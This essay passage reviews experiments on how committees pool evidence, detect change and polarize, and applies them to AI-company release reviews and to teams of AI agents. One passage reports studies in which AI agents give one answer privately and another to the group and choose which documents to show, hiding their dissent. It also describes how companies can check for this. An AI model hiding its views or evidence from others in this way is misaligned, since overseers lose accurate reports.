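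In 1996, the psychologists Norbert Kerr, Robert MacCoun and Geoffrey Kramer reviewed research on bias in individuals and groups and, according to Charness and colleagues, found no simple answer to which is more biased. Baillon and colleagues cite the same review as finding that groups can reduce, reproduce or amplify the biases of individuals. Kerr and his co-authors explained this with a theory by James Davis, in which a group's decision depends on its members' initial views and on the process that combines them. For example, if 60% of people make some mistake, a group of three that follows its majority will make it 65% of the time. The rate falls to 22% if one correct member can always convince the others.

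Whether a committee amplifies a shared bias therefore depends on whether a member who sees the mistake can demonstrate it. An engineer who finds a benchmark's answers in the training data can show them to the other reviewers. It is much harder to refute a vague feeling that the company's models have always turned out fine. If most members share that feeling, discussion and a vote may give it more influence on the decision than it would have if one randomly chosen reviewer decided alone.

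### Noticing a hidden change

A committee may also need to notice, from noisy test results, that a new model can do something its predecessors could not. The closest experiments come from research on central banks. Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve, suspected that committees react slowly. *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (Blinder and Morgan, 2000; revised journal version, 2005) tested this on Princeton students who played two games alone and in groups of five.

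In the urn game, half the balls were blue and half red, until the mix changed to 70:30 in favour of one colour at a random point in the first ten draws. Players could stop at any time and guess which colour had become more common. They began each round with 40 points, gained 60 for the correct colour and lost one for each draw between the change and their guess, whether they guessed early or late. In the economy game, players set interest rates for 20 simulated quarters to keep unemployment near 5% and inflation near 2%. At a random point in the first ten quarters, a lasting shift in demand moved unemployment by 0.3 percentage points, amid random shocks about half as large. Players knew a change was coming, but not when or in which direction.

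| Measure | Urn: alone | Urn: group | Economy: alone | Economy: group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 100 | 83.7 | 86.8 | 85.3 | 88.3 |
| Correct direction | 84.3% | 89.3% | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Average delay after the change | 6.4 draws | 6.6 draws | 2.45 quarters | 2.30 quarters |

Groups were more accurate in both games, and the small differences in delay, measured by how much new data players needed, could have been chance. Blinder and Morgan did not time the decisions but were sure that groups took more time. The groups' accuracy advantage in the urn game shrank from 5.0 to 2.9 percentage points when Blinder and Morgan left out the first ten rounds of each type of play to allow for learning.

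Groups were again compared with their average member, but the urn game also allows a comparison with near-perfect play. Blinder and Morgan calculated that no strategy could average more than 89.25 points, so groups closed at least half of the gap between individuals and the best possible player. By Condorcet's theorem, five people who are each right 84.3% of the time and err independently would produce a correct majority 97% of the time. The groups were right only 89.3% of the time, partly because all five members saw the same draws, so their errors were not independent.

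Groups that needed a majority were as accurate as groups that needed unanimity. Once three or four members agreed, the others almost always joined them immediately. These students had the same evidence and pay-offs, so they had none of the reasons for strategic voting that the theory describes. The result is therefore weak evidence about a committee whose members weigh the harms differently.

Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2005), in *Committees Versus Individuals*, ran a similar economy game for the Bank of England with 170 students at the London School of Economics. Each committee of five set the interest rate at the median of its members' votes. Committees averaged 68 points and individuals 41, while a policy rule based on full knowledge of the simulated economy scored 85. The gap is much larger than at Princeton partly because this game took off four times as many points for missing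 a target. The individuals' average also includes their early attempts, and it rose to 51 in the last four rounds, after everyone had practised.

Lombardelli and colleagues compared committees with their best member. When they identified that person from all the individual rounds, committees did slightly better (68 against 65), though the evidence for a difference was weak. When they used only the final rounds, committees did not do better. The experiment therefore does not show that a committee would do better than a company's best reviewer if the company already knew who that was.

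Lombardelli and colleagues also had every committee play some rounds with discussion and some without. The average score was 67 with discussion and 69 without, so talking did not help. Members who could not talk still saw each other's votes, and the economists think they learned from those votes. Using the median vote may also explain part of the committees' advantage. If one member overreacts in the third quarter and another in the seventh, the median excludes both mistakes, so the committee can outscore all its members even if nobody learns anything. Using the median also protected committees from players who lost control of the economy and scored far below zero.

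A median or majority vote does not always help. In *Groups, Group Members and Individuals* (Hart, Marciano and Winter, 2017), students chose 100 times between two boxes, one with a 60% chance of containing a coin and the other with a 40% chance. Trios that voted without talking chose the better box 73% of the time, and individuals 72%. As in the urn game, all members of a trio saw the same results. The trios also reacted more strongly than individuals to the latest result and switched more often after opening an empty box.

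In *Leadership in Groups*, Blinder and Morgan (2008) repeated the economy game with 252 students at Berkeley and again found that groups beat individuals without needing more data. Groups of eight did only very slightly better than groups of four. Half the groups had a leader, the student with the best individual score, who announced the group's decisions, broke ties and earned double points. Groups with a leader did no better than groups without one. These leaders had little real power, so the result does not show how a committee would behave under a chief executive who can overrule it.

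### Changes that nobody expects

Blinder and Morgan's students knew that exactly one change would come, and soon. Lejarraga, Lejarraga and Gonzalez (2014), in *Decisions from Experience*, gave people much less warning. Twenty individuals and 20 trios played six games, each with 100 choices between two buttons that won or lost points. After each choice, they saw how many points each button would have won or lost. At some point in each game, the better button became the worse one, but the instructions said only that the probabilities might change.

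Before the switch, groups chose the better button 77% of the time and individuals 69%. Afterwards, groups chose the button that was now better 45% of the time and individuals 53%. The groups had learned more from experience, but they kept relying on what they had learned for too long, and neither did better over the whole game.

Lejarraga and colleagues compared groups and individuals with a benchmark they call Bayesian updating, which picks the button with the higher average pay-off so far and gives old and new results equal weight. Groups followed this benchmark more closely than individuals did, both before the odds switched (74% of choices against 67%) and afterwards (68% against 62%). But the benchmark is right only if the odds never change. Someone who thought a change was possible should give recent results more weight, so following the benchmark more closely after the switch took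 the groups further from the right answer.

The groups behaved as if they had better memories, perhaps because members corrected each other's recollections. They also changed buttons less often, on 19% of choices compared with 26% for individuals. Simulated trios that voted by majority adapted sooner than the real ones in most of the games, so majority voting does not seem to explain the real groups' slowness. One of the six games did not fit the pattern, and the researchers could not explain why.

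A review committee could make the same mistake with past releases. Suppose a company's last eight models scored low on a biology test and then caused no harm. If the ninth was trained with a new method, the earlier cases are much weaker evidence about it than they seem. Long-serving members who remember all eight may be slower to see this than a newcomer. Lejarraga and colleagues suggest that groups making repeated decisions may benefit from outsiders who do not share their memories.

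### When each member has a different clue

In most of these experiments, everyone in a group saw the same evidence, but in *Risk taking and information aggregation in groups* (Bougheas, Nieboer and Sefton, 2015), each member had private evidence. Students in Nottingham decided how much of £10 to invest in a gamble that was equally likely to pay off or lose the investment. Each student first drew a card that pointed to the true outcome two times in three, a likelihood ratio of 2. After investing alone, they formed groups of three. Some groups chatted online for five minutes, while members of the others could only report their cards. Each member then chose an investment for the group, and the computer picked one of the three choices at random. Finally, everyone invested alone again with the same information.

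Almost everyone reported their card honestly. When a student's two colleagues both had good cards or both had bad ones, the student seldom moved their investment in the wrong direction (11 of 105 cases). When one colleague had a good card and the other a bad one, the two cancelled out, so the student had no reason to change their investment. In the groups that chatted, 20 of the 34 students in this position changed it anyway, and 15 of those 20 moved away from what their own card suggested. Without chat, 17 of 32 changed it, split almost evenly between moving toward and away from what their own card suggested.

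Bougheas and colleagues call this reverse confirmation bias, because people gave more weight to the clue that contradicted their own. Another explanation is that students decided after the chat that they had relied too heavily on their own card. In either case, a reviewer with a worrying finding might leave a meeting less worried even though the other reviewers' evidence was neutral overall.

Chatting also made groups agree more often. All three members chose the same investment in 14 of the 27 groups that chatted, compared with 6 of the 30 that did not, although they earned nothing extra for agreeing. When they invested alone soon afterwards, only one of the 27 groups still agreed exactly. Some of the agreement came from persuasion, since members' investments stayed closer to those of their own group than to those of other students. The rest seems to have come from consideration for others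 or a wish to fit in. A review committee's unanimous recommendation may likewise hide disagreements that members would reveal if they also gave private estimates after the meeting.

The experiment cannot show whether groups invested better than individuals, because the right amount depends on how much risk a person is willing to take. The economists could judge only whether investments moved in the right direction.

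### From students to safety reviewers

The students who turned over cards could work out the likelihood ratio by counting, which safety reviewers cannot do. The gains from discussion in these experiments are therefore most relevant to the parts of a review where members can show that an answer is correct. They are weaker evidence that a committee will correctly judge how alarming an ambiguous transcript is.

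Reviewers also get much less practice and feedback than Blinder and Morgan's students, who played dozens of rounds and saw their score after each. A company reviews few models near a threshold, and if it holds one back, it may never find out whether the model would have done harm. So a committee may not improve with experience as the students did, though it also has fewer old results that it might weigh too heavily.

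Reviewers' expertise could make the benefit of a committee smaller or larger. Much of the gain in the Bank of England experiment came from cancelling out very poor play, and specialists may make fewer very bad judgements. But they may also have more useful things to tell each other. Lombardelli and colleagues mention that their finding about discussion differed from the results of earlier trials on the Bank's own staff, who knew far more about monetary policy than the students did.

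Finally, the experimenters chose the goal and paid all members of a group equally for reaching it. Two reviews from 2012, one by Gary Charness and Matthias Sutter and the other by Tamar Kugler, Edgar Kausel and Martin Kocher, found that groups usually come closer than individuals to the rational, self-interested choices of economic theory. This helps safety only if the committee members' interests match the public's, and they may not if members own shares in the company.

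## Experiments on pooling information that members hold separately

Each student in the experiment by Bougheas and colleagues had only one card to report, but safety reviewers may each know dozens of things about a model. A meeting has time for only some of them. Psychologists study such meetings using hidden profiles, like the one with Ana, Ben and Carla, in which the shared evidence favours the wrong option and the private evidence, once combined, favours the right one.

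### An election with divided evidence

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student body president. Each candidate had 16 attributes, such as a grade average or a position on dormitory rules, which other students had rated in advance as good, neutral or bad. Some groups received the full profiles. In the rest, each member read only 10 attributes per candidate, but the four members together had all 16. The table shows one of the two ways Stasser and Titus divided the attributes among members.

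| Candidate | Full profile (good / neutral / bad) | What each member read |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 / 4 / 4 | 2 / 4 / 4 |
| B | 4 / 8 / 4 | 4 / 5 / 1 |
| C | 4 / 8 / 4 | 1 / 8 / 1 |

Candidate A had twice as many good points as either rival, but each student read about only two of those good points, along with all of A's faults. In one version, B seemed to have four good points and one fault. In the other, half of each group read papers that favoured B and half read papers that favoured C, because Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to bring out more information. They warned the students that other members of their group might have read different information. The students noted their first choice, handed back the papers and then discussed the candidates.

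When every member had the full profiles, 15 of 18 groups chose A, but only 7 of 38 did when the profiles were divided among members. In the version shown in the table, 25% of members preferred A before the discussion and 24% of groups chose A after it, so these groups did no better than their average member. Disagreement didn't help either, since only 2 of 17 groups chose A when members' papers conflicted.

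Discussion rarely overturned the initial balance of opinion. Of the 56 groups, 52 chose a candidate who had started with at least as many supporters as any rival. All seven groups that chose A when the profiles were divided among members happened to include at least two people who preferred A before the discussion.

Stasser and Titus asked students to list everything they remembered before and after the discussion, and inferred from these lists what the groups had talked about. They did not record the discussions. Afterwards, students remembered the winner's good points better, most of which they had all read beforehand. In an effective exchange, they would have learned about the winner's faults, since each of them had read about few or none.

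The "best" candidate in this experiment, A, is the one with the most attributes that students like. A third of the students who read the full profiles initially preferred someone else, so the choice is partly a matter of judgment. The fair standard for groups with divided profiles is therefore the 83% that groups with full profiles reached, not 100%.

### Why private findings stay private

The simplest explanation is that an item known to everyone has more chances to come up. If each of n members mentions a given item with probability p, the chance that at least one of them mentions an item they all know is

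$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each of five members has an independent 30% chance of mentioning any item they know, an item they all know comes up 83% of the time, and an item only one member knows comes up 30% of the time. If the right decision depends on three findings, each known to a different member, all three come up only 3% of the time. Adding three members to the committee raises the chance for a shared item to 94% but leaves the chance for a private one at 30%. This gap arises even though nobody hides anything or has a motive to. A more thorough discussion narrows it. If each member has an 80% chance of mentioning an item, a shared item is almost certain to come up and a private one has an 80% chance, but all three private findings still come up only about half the time.

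Some groups hardly exchange facts because members start by announcing which option they prefer and then negotiate. Two experiments by Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt, which Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) describe in *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'*, suggest that this makes their decisions much worse. In one experiment, 7% of real groups that stated their preferences first solved the hidden profile, compared with 40% of groups that began with the facts. In the other, the colleagues were fictitious, so participants could not negotiate. Even so, 61% of people found the right answer when they did not know their colleagues' preferences, compared with 28% when they did, even if one of those preferences was for the right option. Knowing colleagues' preferences seems to make people pay less attention to the evidence.

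Members may also misjudge a new fact after they hear it. Tobias Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt argued in 2003 that people favour information that fits their existing preference, so they can stay with the wrong option even when they have all the evidence. According to Nicholson and colleagues, Nadira Faulmüller and co-authors later calculated that almost half of all groups would fail for this reason even if members exchanged every fact and coordinated perfectly. Under Bayes' rule, a finding's likelihood ratio should not depend on which option the listener already prefers.

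However, listeners can't check private findings, which is a good reason to discount them. Suppose a test gives a worrying result for 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones, a ratio of 4. If the only reviewer who saw the result reports it the wrong way round one time in ten, worrying reports will come from 74% of dangerous models and 26% of safe ones, and the ratio falls to about 2.8. If four colleagues have seen the same result, they can correct the mistake. Dennis Stewart and Garold Stasser suggested in 1995 that groups give more weight to shared facts because other members can confirm them. If the reviewer brings the test transcript, the others can check the result themselves and don't need to discount it.

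People also earn approval for saying what others want to hear. In a 2014 experiment by Mojzisch and co-authors, again described by Nicholson and colleagues, participants exchanged information with an invented partner. They thought better of partners who mentioned facts that supported their own preference. Participants who received such approval rated themselves as more competent, and it led them to mention more facts of the same kind. In a hidden profile, the facts that support everyone's preference are mostly ones that everyone already knows.

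### How large the bias is and how much it matters

The broadest summary of this research, *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009), is a meta-analysis that statistically combines the results of 72 studies with 4,795 groups. Teams that shared more information performed better, with a correlation of 0.42. The correlation was 0.50 for sharing facts that only one member knew and 0.32 for talking openly in general.

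Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch also estimated the shared-information bias, a group's tendency to discuss and weigh what all members already know more than what only one of them knows. Across 23 studies of hidden profiles, groups spent much more time on shared facts than on private ones, a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations. The bias was larger in tasks that call for judgment (a correlation of 0.86) than in tasks with a demonstrably correct answer (0.62), though only four studies used judgment tasks. A committee may therefore pool its information least well when it discusses how much risk is acceptable or how alarming an ambiguous transcript is.

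In 2010, Torsten Reimer and co-authors combined 45 effects from 20 publications and again found that groups preferred shared information, but the bias was smaller than they had expected. It was smaller still when groups had few options, when they had less than 30 minutes, and when the task was a hidden profile instead of a choice between equally good options. A release decision has few options, so a committee making one may show less of this bias. The result for short meetings is harder to explain, because the sampling account implies that longer discussions give private facts a better chance of coming up. But that result comes from comparing different experiments, and those with longer discussions may have differed in other ways.

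A third meta-analysis, by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod in 2012, covered 65 studies. Nicholson and colleagues report that the quality of a group's decision correlated at 0.56 with how much of the private information came out at all, but at only 0.25 with the share of discussion spent on it. This makes the dispute about the size of the bias less important. A committee can spend most of its meeting on the Capabilities Report that everyone has read and still decide well, as long as each private finding comes up and somebody takes it in. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found the same pattern in groups of three that had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about shared facts, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed.

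These correlations probably overstate what a company would gain by making reviewers share more, because capable, well-motivated groups may both share more and decide better. Sharing also correlated more strongly with ratings of a team's performance (0.51) than with objective measures such as profits or simulation scores (0.21).

Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch also note that the teams that most need to share information tend to share the least. Teams shared more when their members were similar to each other and when more members could have found the right answer alone. A company that adds a virologist and an outside security expert to its committee brings in knowledge the other members lack, but those members may hear less of it than the company expects.

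### Payment, memory and written reports

Stasser and Titus's students had no stake in the outcome and might not have tried very hard. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2009), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, repeated the election with plain ratings instead of descriptions, and paid each member $1 for every good attribute of the chosen candidate, minus 50 cents for every bad one. With the profiles in the table above, A was worth $6 and B $2. Groups that had to rely on memory found the best candidate in 2 of 18 attempts, fewer than they would have by guessing. When members could bring their papers to the discussion, groups found the best candidate in all 12 attempts.

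Some arithmetic explains why memory matters so much. Let p be the chance that a member remembers any one item, and let c = 1 − (1 − p)⁴ be the chance that at least one of four members remembers a shared item. Suppose that members report everything they remember. A's eight good points are private and A's four faults are shared, so A will appear to be worth 8p − 2c dollars on average. B's four good points are shared and B's four faults are private, so B will appear to be worth 4c − 2p. A looks better only if

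$$8p-2c > 4c-2p, \quad\text{or}\quad 10p > 6c$$

which requires p to be above about 0.58. The students remembered 33% of what they had read. At that rate, A appears to be worth $1.05 and B $2.54, even if every member is completely open.

In a second experiment, Lightle and colleagues cut the number of attributes to seven per candidate, and students remembered 85% of their information correctly. With that much correct information to share, groups should have found the best candidate 78% of the time, but they did so only 35% of the time. That is much better than the 5% of individuals who preferred the best candidate beforehand, but hardly better than guessing. The main reason for the shortfall was that students also remembered 13% of their information wrongly. Groups corrected mistakes about shared items in 124 of 141 cases, but nobody could correct a mistake about a private item, and the case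 for the best candidate depended on private items. Lightle and colleagues estimate that groups would have succeeded 67% of the time if they could have corrected private mistakes as often as shared ones, which would have prevented almost half of the failures.

These groups were good at using the information that reached them. They filled in a checklist as they talked and chose the candidate it favoured 93% of the time. Groups may also spend some of their time on shared facts correcting each other's memories of them, so that time is not necessarily wasted.

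Reviewers with a Capabilities Report in front of them are more like the groups that kept their papers, so the worst results probably don't apply to the contents of the report. But those papers listed ratings with known values, which the groups only had to read out and add up, whereas a red-team transcript has no agreed value. Reviewers are also unlikely to remember everything in a long report, and having the report at hand helps only if somebody looks up the right page. Lightle and colleagues argue that the memory errors in their experiments represent the limited ability of people in real meetings to process and express what they know. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

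A report also changes which facts are shared, because all the reviewers learn what it includes while anything omitted stays with whoever noticed it. An engineer's doubt about whether a test drew out the model's full abilities may then be the only information that isn't shared, and it has to compete for attention with two hundred pages that everyone has read. If the engineer has misread a log, nobody else will notice. Lightle and colleagues therefore recommend duplicating some work, so that at least two people know each important fact at first hand.

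### How often evidence has this shape

Hidden profiles are an unusual way to divide evidence, and critics can fairly object that psychologists design them to make groups fail. Stasser and Titus themselves give an example with seven arguments for option A and four for option B, all equally strong. Three people each know a different part of this evidence. If each person knows three arguments for A and two for B, everyone prefers A from the start, and the group will choose correctly even if nobody mentions an argument that only they know. B looks better to everyone only if each person knows all four arguments for B and just three of those for A.

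*Process gains in group decision making*, by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, instead treats hidden profiles as tasks on which a group could outperform individuals. If a typical member already prefers the right option, a company could ask one person or take a vote without holding a meeting. If hidden profiles are rare, groups will seldom fail in this way, but discussion will also seldom improve on a vote. Sharing information may still be useful in other tasks, since Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found correlations of about 0.36 between sharing and performance in tasks without a hidden profile. Better information can also make a committee's estimate more accurate without changing its choice.

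Nobody seems to have counted how often the evidence about AI models forms a hidden profile, but a simple model gives a rough estimate of how often chance alone would produce one. Suppose that safe and dangerous models are equally common and the two possible mistakes are equally bad. Three reviewers each have a private finding that is right 70% of the time. All three have also seen a test result that carries as much weight as two such findings, so it is right 84% of the time. No single finding outweighs the test, so each reviewer, judging alone, follows the test. The pooled evidence contradicts the test only when all three private findings do, which happens in about 8% of cases. Pooling raises the committee's accuracy from 84% to 88%, or to 90% with five reviewers. These gains are useful but far smaller than the gap between 18% and 83% in Stasser and Titus's experiment.

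In an AI company, however, information isn't distributed at random. Standard benchmark results go into the report for everyone to read, while odd observations tend to stay with the person who made them. If a dangerous model scores low on the benchmarks, the shared evidence will be reassuring and the first worrying signs will be known only to individuals. The opposite can also happen, for example if only one engineer knows that contamination caused an alarming score.

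Other features of a review make hidden profiles less likely. A striking finding spreads through a company quickly, and staff who compile a report can collect observations before the committee meets. Astra's case was probably not a hidden profile, since the early test results pointed to the same conclusion that OpenAI finally reached. When the stakes call for a cut-off as low as 5%, reassuring shared evidence will often not be enough to justify a release.

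### AI agents with divided evidence

Companies may use AI agents, language models that carry out tasks with some independence, to run evaluations, search transcripts or discuss the results. If each agent runs its own tool, a hidden profile can easily arise. *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) gives a medical example in which several agents read a patient's chart that suggests a heart attack. Three of them each get one more result from their own tool, and only the three results together point to a tear in the aorta.

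The main test of teams of AI agents is HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks that Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) describe in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. In one task, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge on one route, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together, these facts rule out the bridge. Averaged over 15 models, teams chose correctly 30% of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the information chose correctly 81% of the time.

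The dam task differs from Stasser and Titus's election, in which each good point about A favored A on its own. A fact that means little alone barely changes the probability its holder reports, so a formula that combines the agents' probabilities cannot recover what the facts imply together. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) uses information theory to measure this kind of loss, which can occur even when every agent reports a perfectly accurate probability. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) points to a more hopeful result, that ideal Bayesian reasoners who exchange beliefs can converge towards predictions that combine their information. But if neither fact changes its holder's belief, the others learn nothing from hearing that belief. A committee can have the same problem if one reviewer knows that a model can plan an attack and another knows that its safeguards fail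 in long conversations.

People also found these tasks hard. On three of them, human groups were right 39% of the time after discussion, while people who had all the information were right 60% of the time. Teams of GPT-4.1 agents, a model from 2025, scored 23% after discussion, and single agents with full information scored 73%. Li and colleagues designed or selected the tasks to be hidden profiles. They had GPT-4.1 write 200 more tasks and kept only the 57 that it usually solved with full information and rarely solved without it. HiddenBench therefore measures how well agents handle hidden profiles, not how often they encounter them.

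To find out what goes wrong, Li and colleagues made every agent disclose all its facts in the first round. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 4% to 93%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17% to 98%. The agents could reason well enough once they had the facts, but without forced disclosure they had not shared their own facts or asked for those of others. Telling GPT-4.1 to share everything helped less, raising its accuracy on three tasks to 47%. Longer discussions did not solve the problem. Larger teams gained less from discussion, which added 35 percentage points in teams of three and less than one point in teams of seven, although the larger teams worked on different tasks and only a handful of them.

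Newer models still had this problem in August 2026. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) ran HiddenBench on 12 open-weight models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the strongest, was right 95% of the time with full information but 43% of the time after a discussion in which agents took turns. They then added a controller, a program that tracks disagreement, repetition and new evidence and decides who should speak next and about what. A controller that followed simple rules raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy to 100% and the average for all 12 models from 26% to 83%. It helped most when it asked an agent that had spoken little to share its most telling facts. Stronger models may pool information well without a controller, but a company that wants to rely on a team of agents should test the team, since one agent's high score with all the evidence is little indication of how the team will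 perform.

An error in shared material can do more harm than the division of evidence. In one set of tests in *Right Answers, Wrong States* (2026), agents' scores fell by about a third when they held different parts of the information and by about two thirds when their shared context was also unreliable. In a safety review, a mistake in an AI-written summary could therefore mislead every agent and human reviewer who reads it.

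Agents may also keep a disagreement to themselves. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) describes tests in which agents gave one answer privately and another to the group, and chose which of their documents to show the others. Discussion helped less when agents withheld dissent. A company can check for this more easily with agents than with employees, because it can ask every agent for a private answer at every stage. It can also trace which facts reached the agent that wrote the final assessment, give the same model all the evidence, and compare the two answers. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* uses this method to distinguish facts that never reached the final agent from facts that it misused.

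Language models can also help people pool what they know. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), human groups worked on a hidden-profile task about job-style candidates, some with a language model as facilitator. When the model facilitated the group as a whole, members revealed more private facts about the right candidate than in groups without a facilitator. They also seemed to repeat shared facts less often, but that difference could have been due to chance. When the model worked with members individually, it did not clearly increase the number of private facts they revealed.

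## Experiments on risky choice and polarization

A committee can share its evidence well and still change its attitude to risk during discussion. Psychologists discovered this in the 1960s, when the first experiments suggested that groups take more risks than individuals. Many had expected groups to be more cautious.

### From the risky shift to group polarization

The earliest evidence came from James Stoner's *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*, a 1961 master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Stoner's subjects read stories about people who had to choose between a safe option and a riskier, more rewarding one. Groups recommended more risk than their members had recommended alone.

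*Group Influence on Individual Risk Taking* (1962) tested this effect, soon known as the risky shift, with 12 such stories. Subjects named the lowest chance of success at which they would recommend the risky option, so a drop from six in ten to five in ten counted as taking more risk. Groups again took more risk than their members had in private. When members answered privately again, they took as much risk as their groups had, and the change was still present two to six weeks later. People who had no discussion did not shift.

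Nobody can show that five in ten is a better answer than six in ten, so this experiment can't establish whether the groups' judgment improved. But it suggests that discussion changed members' private opinions, not just what they were willing to say in front of the others.

Researchers then found stories that made groups more cautious. The psychologist Roger Brown suggested in 1965 that groups move towards whatever their members value in a given situation, whether boldness or caution. The odds also matter. In *Group Risk-Taking in a Two-Choice Situation*, Zajonc, Wolosin and colleagues varied the probabilities of two events but kept the expected winnings constant. Groups were more cautious than individuals when the probabilities were 60% and 40%, but tended to take more risk when they were 80% and 20%.

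In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed that the effect is not limited to risk. As Brauer et al. (1995) describe, French students who already liked Charles de Gaulle liked him more after discussion, and their negative view of Americans became more negative. Psychologists call it group polarization when discussion moves a group further in the direction its members already leaned. *Rhetorically-Induced Group Polarization in Small Opinion Networks* (2017) defines this measurably as a case where all members start on the same side of a neutral point and their average moves further from that point. Suppose three reviewers rate a release at +1, +2 and +3 on a scale from −5 (certainly hold back) to +5 (certainly release). If they all settle on +3, the group has polarized, although its members now agree perfectly.

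Hundreds of experiments, on topics from punishment to politics, have found that discussion pushes groups further in the direction their members already lean. Being a group therefore doesn't in itself make a review committee bold or timid. If a company picks five reviewers who all lean towards releasing a model, discussion will probably strengthen that view, and the same applies if they all lean against it.

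### New arguments and comparison with others

Psychologists have two main explanations for group polarization. According to persuasive-arguments theory, people who lean the same way know mostly arguments for that side, but not all the same ones. If three reviewers each know two arguments for release and one against, with no overlap, then after a full exchange each knows six for and three against. The lead for release has grown from one argument to three. According to social comparison theory, people want to seem at least as committed as their colleagues to what the group values. When they learn that others hold the shared view more strongly than they had assumed, they move further in that direction.

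*Depolarization of attitudes in groups* tested the two theories by putting two opposed subgroups into the same discussion. The gap between the subgroups should grow under the comparison account, because members compare themselves with their own side. It should shrink under the arguments account, because each side hears arguments it did not know. The gap shrank greatly in two experiments with 455 students, although the groups as a whole also polarized slightly in the usual way. The subgroups moved closest together on less popular topics, where members had probably heard fewer of the arguments before.

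*Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* defended the view that arguments alone adequately explain group polarization. It disputed the position of Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron, who thought that social comparison motivates people to shift their views and that arguments only make the shift easier. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review concluded that both causes operate together, with arguments usually having the larger effect.

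The difference matters to a review committee because a new argument can be good evidence, while a colleague's enthusiasm usually adds little once everyone has heard the reasons for it. A third cause, repetition, adds no evidence. Brauer et al. found that people's attitudes become more extreme when they repeat them. A long meeting in which everyone restates their position could therefore make a committee's views more extreme even if nobody learns anything.

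Like-minded groups do not always polarize. Jachimowicz and Puppe, in *Deliberation in group decisions*, had groups decide how to divide money between themselves and others. They expected like-minded groups to become more extreme, but discussion made preferences more moderate. This task has an obvious compromise, an equal split, which may have made moderation easier. A choice between releasing a model and holding it back has no such midpoint unless the committee can ask for more tests or a limited release.

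### Juries that award more than their members would

The best-known study of such shifts in a practical setting is about punitive damages, the money a court orders a defendant to pay as punishment. In *Deliberating about Dollars*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000) recruited more than 3,000 people eligible for jury service and formed over 500 mock juries of six. Each person first considered a case alone, rated how severely the defendant deserved punishment, and chose an amount in dollars. The jury then discussed the case and agreed on a shared rating and amount.

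Discussion polarized the juries' punishment ratings, raising them when jurors initially favoured severe punishment and lowering them when jurors favoured mild punishment. Dollar awards, however, were systematically higher than the median of the jurors' private awards. In 27% of juries, the award matched or exceeded the highest amount any member had favoured beforehand. Sunstein and colleagues call this a severity shift and attribute it to a rhetorical asymmetry, in which arguments for a higher award persuade people more easily than arguments for a lower one.

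Discussion also made awards less predictable, even though the average of six independent amounts should vary much less than one person's amount. The average's standard deviation, a measure of spread, would be 1/√6 of an individual's, or about 41%. If discussion then tripled every award, the spread would also triple, to 122% of an individual's, and the defendant would face more uncertainty with a jury than with one randomly chosen juror. The real shifts were less uniform than in this example, which adds still more variation. Jurors also had no common way of turning their outrage into dollars, so an award could depend heavily on which amounts came up in the discussion.

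The release decision has a similar weak point because an estimate of the harm from a bad release, unlike a probability of danger, has no obvious upper limit, and reviewers may have no shared way of putting a number on it. Nobody knows whether the case for caution or the case for release would have the rhetorical advantage in an AI company, since vivid descriptions of a catastrophe and a launch date may both be hard to argue against.

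Groups whose answers move further apart after discussion can still be useful if someone combines those answers. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017) reports an experiment in which members of a large audience gave numerical estimates alone, discussed them in small groups and then revised them. Estimates within each group converged, while the groups' averages spread further apart. Yet the average of just five revised estimates, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of everyone's initial estimates. The questions had correct answers, unlike the choice of how much risk to accept.

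### Gambles for real money

Participants in later economic experiments won or lost real money, unlike the subjects who read Stoner's stories. Shupp and Williams (2008), in *Risk preference differentials of small groups and individuals*, asked 52 individuals and 16 groups of three how much they would pay for lotteries with a 10% to 90% chance of winning $20 per person. The groups talked face to face and had to agree. A risk-neutral buyer would pay the expected value, such as $4 for a 20% chance of $20, and a risk-averse buyer would pay less.

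When the chance of winning was 40% or lower, groups were more cautious than individuals and offered much less than the expected value. At 50% to 70%, both were risk-averse, with no clear difference between them. At 80% and above, groups offered about the expected value, slightly more than individuals did, so they were if anything less cautious.

Baker, Laury and Williams (2008), in *Comparing small-group and individual behavior in lottery-choice experiments*, found a related pattern with a different task. Groups and individuals made ten choices between a safer lottery, with two similar prizes, and a riskier one, with a large prize and a small one. The chance of the larger prize in each lottery rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Overall, groups and individuals chose the safer lottery about equally often, but groups' choices were closer to risk-neutral at both ends of the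 range, where the better option is easiest to recognise.

One way to explain such patterns is that a group often follows its middle member, as in this example with invented prices.

| Chance of winning $20 | Expected value | Three private prices | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $4 | $2, $3, $10 | $5 | $3 |
| 90% | $18 | $10, $17, $18 | $15 | $17 |

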